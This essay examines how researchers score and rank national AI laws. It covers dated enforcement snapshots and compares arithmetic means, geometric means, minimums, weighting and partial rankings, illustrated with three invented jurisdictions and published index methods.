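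A company may also behave well for reasons other than the law. If a signatory of the EU's voluntary Code tests its models for dangerous abilities, the reason could be the Act, the Code, its own policy or a customer's demands. Researchers can look for changes around the date a duty began, or compare signatories with companies that refused to sign. Soares names Meta as one that hasn't signed, but a comparison with one company isn't strong evidence, and the Act binds Meta too.

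Public records differ between countries as well. Jackson and Roe note that British and Japanese financial regulators rely heavily on informal discussion, while American ones bring more formal cases. An index of published penalties would rank the American regulators higher even if companies in all three countries behaved equally well. Some AI regulators will probably publish every order, while others will publish anonymous totals or settle matters in meetings that leave no public record.

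A one-word rating of enforcement can hide whether a law is being enforced. Sharma and colleagues rate enforcement as "strong" in the EU and China and "moderate" in the United States. They studied high-risk uses of AI and wrote before August 2026. Most of the EU's rules didn't apply to those uses then and still don't, so "strong" can only describe the rules' design. The researchers acknowledge that their enforcement data, especially for China, come from secondary sources.

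### A date for every score

Schwab and colleagues froze their data on 30 July 2026 and deposit numbered snapshots as they revise it. The Commission gained its powers over model providers three days after that cutoff. A study with a cutoff of 3 August could describe the same EU provisions as enforceable, and both studies would be right. A reader who didn't know the two cutoff dates might think that one team had made a mistake or that the EU had passed a new law in between.

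Each entry should have at least three dates: when the duty began, when an authority could first enforce it, and when the researcher last checked for activity. When something changes, the researcher should add a new snapshot without changing the old one, so that others can reproduce earlier results. A table labelled only "2026–27" could be wrong about three jurisdictions, because by the end of January 2027 New York's law should be in force, South Korea's minimum grace period will have ended, and the Commission may have opened its investigations.

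Researchers should publish this information beside the text score without changing the score, so that they can still test whether better-staffed regulators get more compliance from equally strict laws. The EU's entry for authority to intervene could read: "3, binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026; about 72 staff in two teams; information requests sent; no formal investigation or fine announced; checked 6 December 2026." If the Commission opens a case the following week, the score of 3 will stay the same, though everything after the staffing figure may need updating.

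## How should scores on different dimensions be combined?

Suppose researchers have scored the AI laws of three invented jurisdictions from 0 to 4 on four dimensions.

| | Coverage | Testing | Verification | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A has demanding rules on testing and outside checks, but no official can act if a model does badly. B is moderate on every dimension. C has wide coverage and strong verification but requires little testing.

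An ordinary average ranks A first. Two other common methods rank B first, and an average that gives more weight to the last dimension ranks C first. The standard guide to choosing between such methods is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A composite indicator, or composite index, is a single number that combines several scores.

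### Putting measures on one scale

Some features of a law come with their own units, such as days or dollars. Researchers have to *normalise* these, or put them on a common scale, before they can average them. A common method is min–max normalisation:

I = (x − min) ÷ (max − min)

Min–max normalisation sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The OECD warns that extreme values can distort the result, as happens with fines for breaking AI laws. The EU's maximum of $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover is far above California's $1 million per violation and South Korea's roughly $20,000. The EU therefore gets 1, South Korea 0 and California less than 0.002. California's fine is about fifty times South Korea's, but their scores are almost the same. Taking logarithms first would give California just under 0.4. Either version is defensible, but a researcher has to decide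 whether a tenfold increase in a fine matters equally at every level.

Scores based on written anchors don't need this step, because every dimension already runs from 0 to 4. But a 3 for coverage and a 3 for testing each mean only that a law met the second-highest description on that dimension, and nobody has shown that those two descriptions are equally strict.

### Two averages and a minimum

In the formulas below, xᵢ is the score on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are equal and add up to 1, so each of the four dimensions has a weight of ¼.

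| Method | Formula | Can strength make up for weakness? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Σ wᵢxᵢ | Yes, at a constant rate | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Geometric mean | Π xᵢ^wᵢ | Partly, and less as the weak score falls | 0 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Minimum | min(xᵢ) | No | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For B, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 2.45. For A, one of the scores is 0, so the geometric mean is 0 however high the others are.

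The three methods belong to one family, the generalised mean, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, use to compare methods:

M = (Σ wᵢxᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

A power mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The choice of method therefore determines how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

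The OECD illustrates the difference between arithmetic and geometric means with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on all four dimensions. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives a government more reason to work on its weak points. If each country raised its second score by one, the first country's geometric mean would rise by 19 percent and the second's by 4 percent.

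The best way to combine scores for AI laws depends on whether strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. The minimum suits a law whose parts are all necessary. For example, even a strong power to stop dangerous models does nothing about models that the law doesn't cover. Testing and verification are closer to substitutes, since a thorough outside examination can find what a developer's own tests missed. The arithmetic mean treats every pair of dimensions as substitutes and the minimum treats no pair that way, so I doubt that either is right for all four dimensions.

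The geometric mean behaves oddly when a score is near zero, though it otherwise looks like a sensible compromise. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, avoids zeros by replacing them with one billionth. That would give A a geometric mean of about 0.016, still the lowest of the three. If A's legislature then let an official demand information from developers, A's score for authority to intervene would rise to 1. Its geometric mean would rise to 2.83, the highest of the three, although the official still couldn't stop anything.

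### What a weight means

Doubling the weight of the last dimension changes the arithmetic means to 2.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 2.6 for C, so C now leads even though no law or score has changed.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that in an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one dimension can replace the other. If the power to stop models had twice the weight of testing, C would gain as much from raising its score on that power by one point as from raising its testing score by two. People usually choose weights to show how important they think each dimension is, but someone who thinks the power to stop models is twice as important as testing may still reject that trade.

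Equal weighting is also a choice. If researchers split testing into two items, such as tests before and after release, and each jurisdiction kept the same score on both, testing would have two-fifths of the total weight, and B would overtake C. Overlapping dimensions cause a similar problem, because a duty to hire outside testers could raise a law's scores for both testing and verification. The OECD advises against cutting the weight of two indicators just because they are correlated, since they may measure different things. Researchers have to look at what each indicator covers to tell whether they overlap.

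Asking experts to divide a fixed number of points between the dimensions makes the judgment more open. According to the OECD, this works for up to ten or twelve indicators, but experts may give extra points to whatever they think governments have neglected. The "benefit of the doubt" method instead gives each jurisdiction the weights that maximize its score. In the example, all three jurisdictions would get full marks, because each leads under some set of weights.

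A dimension's weight also doesn't determine how much it affects the ranking. The OECD's example is the Technology Achievement Index, a UN index with eight equally weighted indicators. Removing two of them, telephones and electricity, left 18 of 23 countries at the same rank. *Ratings and rankings* examined six indices and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched each variable's actual influence. A dimension on which nearly every AI law scored 4 would have little influence on the ranking, whatever its weight.

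For weights that do express importance, the OECD describes a method that compares jurisdictions two at a time. The one with the higher score on a dimension gets that dimension's whole weight, and they split it equally if they tie. With equal weights, A beats B by 0.75 to 0.25, C beats B by 0.625 to 0.375, and A and C tie. B comes last, although it led on the geometric mean and the minimum. The method ignores the size of each gap, so A's complete lack of power to stop a model counts against it no more than a one-point difference would.

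### Ordered scores have no fixed distances

Even the simple average assumes that the steps between scores are equal, which is doubtful. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the numbers on their 1-to-5 scale put the descriptions in order but don't establish equal intervals between them. The same is true here. For example, nothing in the scale for authority to intervene makes the step from 1 to 2 (from advice to enforceable orders) the same size as the step from 3 to 4 (from only being able to withdraw a model after release to also being able to stop the release in advance).

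Suppose the researchers decide that the step from 1 to 2 is the biggest, and replace the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. The order of the descriptions stays the same. B now has the highest arithmetic mean, at 3.25, while A and C both have 3.0.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Renumbering the same five descriptions from 1 to 5 would raise every arithmetic mean by one and leave their order unchanged. The geometric means would become 3.34 for A, 3.46 for B and 3.50 for C, which puts C ahead of B. Geometric means suit quantities such as weight, for which zero means "none" and 4 is twice as much as 2, but anchored scores lack these properties.

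Ranking by the lowest score gives the same order if every dimension is renumbered in the same way, provided higher scores stay higher. But it assumes that scores on different dimensions are comparable, so that C's 1 for testing is worse than B's 2 for verification.

### How much rankings move in practice

With real data, the choice of method can matter a great deal or hardly at all. In the OECD's example, with equal weights throughout, South Korea ranked 5th of 23 countries for technology using the arithmetic mean, 9th using the pairwise method and 16th using the geometric mean.

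The OECD then ran an *uncertainty analysis*, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen methods to see how far the ranks move. The choices included how to normalise the data, whether to leave out an indicator, which weights to use and how to combine the scores. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank, and those in the middle of the table moved most.

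A *sensitivity analysis* shows which choice is responsible. It calculates the share of the variation that each choice explains by itself:

S = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

Y is the result (here, the average change in rank), X is one of the choices, E[Y | X] is the average result for each option under that choice, and V is the variance. The method of combining scores explained about 25 percent of the variation, leaving out an indicator explained 15 percent, and the weighting method explained 4 percent. Normalisation explained almost nothing. About half of the variation came from combinations of choices, so testing one choice at a time would have missed much of it.

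The choice of averaging method doesn't always change rankings much. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI. Switching from arithmetic to geometric means moved its jurisdictions by only 1.13 places on average, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

How much rankings differ between methods probably depends largely on how uneven the scores are. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 13 methods to ten invented countries. The ranks of three countries with fairly even scores varied by two places or less. A rich country that scored zero on both environmental measures ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the method, and one method excluded it. The team designed the data to include such extremes, so the example doesn't show how common they are. But scores for AI laws can be just as uneven. California's SB 53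 scores 3 for timing and internal use but 0 for authority to intervene, so its geometric mean would be 0 whatever its other scores.

### Reporting results without forcing a winner

The simplest remedy is to publish the *profile*, meaning all the separate scores. Readers who care most about one dimension can then look up its score, and anyone can recalculate the total with different weights.

Researchers can still rank some laws without choosing weights. One law is at least as strict as another if its score is equal or higher on every dimension. A, B and C can't be ranked this way, because each scores higher than each of the others on at least one dimension. But if a fourth jurisdiction, D, scored 3, 2, 2 and 1, B would be stricter than D under any positive weights. The result is a *partial ranking*, which leaves some pairs unranked. This method requires only that the scores on each dimension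 be in the right order.

The drawback is that adding dimensions leaves fewer pairs of laws that can be ranked. If scores were random, independent and never tied, one law would outscore the other on all four dimensions in one of every eight pairs. With eight dimensions, it would do so in one of every 128. Real scores often tie and tend to rise together, so the true figures should be higher. Researchers should also check that a ranking holds when coders disagree. If lawyers can defend a score of either 2 or 3, the ranking should be the same with both.

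Researchers can also set minimum conditions, such as at least 1 on every dimension and at least 2 on the power to stop a model. B and C would then pass, but A would fail however good its testing rules were. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend such "veto thresholds" for essential things, and the World Internet Conference also uses required conditions to set its tiers. But raising the minimum for testing from 1 to 2 would exclude C, so researchers should set and justify the conditions before they see the scores.

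Researchers who do calculate a total should vary the weights and report the range of ranks. If each dimension in the example can have 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the weight, there are 44 possible sets of weights.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights in which it leads alone | 25 | 2 | 12 |
| Range of ranks | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Range from minimum to equal-weight mean | 0–3.0 | 2–2.5 | 1–2.75 |

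The other five sets produce ties for first place. A leads most often, but this doesn't mean there is a 57 percent chance that A is strictest, because different limits on the weights would change the count. The last row follows a suggestion in *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) to publish an interval that covers different views on whether strengths can offset weaknesses. A's wide interval shows readers that it has a serious gap despite its high average.

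Prabhakar and colleagues add a rule against choosing weights to get a preferred result. Researchers may use their own weights only if they declare them before scoring, and they must also publish the result under the default weights.

### The case for a single number

Many researchers and officials still want a single score, for good reasons. The OECD notes that people find a composite easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, and that it can show progress over time. It also quotes the argument that a "bottom line" attracts the media and, through them, policymakers.

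A single number is also useful in statistics. Someone testing whether strict laws drive AI companies away might have data on only 24 countries, too few to reliably estimate the separate effects of eight dimensions, but an index would replace those eight variables with one.

But the result then depends on the chosen weights. If a researcher assumes that investment equals a + b × Σ wᵢxᵢ, then one more point on dimension i changes investment by b × wᵢ. Equal weights therefore assume that every dimension has the same effect. Suppose testing duties deter companies and the other seven dimensions have no effect. The index would mix one relevant score with seven irrelevant ones, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that strict laws don't affect investment. It would be better to use only the one or two dimensions that the theory is about, or at least to repeat the test with several sets of weights.

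Public attention also has a drawback, as the World Bank found when governments cared enough about their *Doing Business* rank to seek changes to it. The OECD thinks an index can still be valid without an objective way to set weights, provided the whole process is transparent. Transparency lets readers see that A leads because its testing rules offset its lack of power to stop a model. Readers still have to decide whether they accept that trade-off, but they can't tell this from a headline that gives only the ranking.

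Some organisations publish indicators without a total score. According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, a UN expert group on alternatives to GDP produced a dashboard of indicators in 2026 but did not propose a way to combine them into one index. For AI law, a count such as "two of the three jurisdictions let an authority order a developer to reduce a risk" can be a good headline, because it is as short as a ranking and needs no weights.
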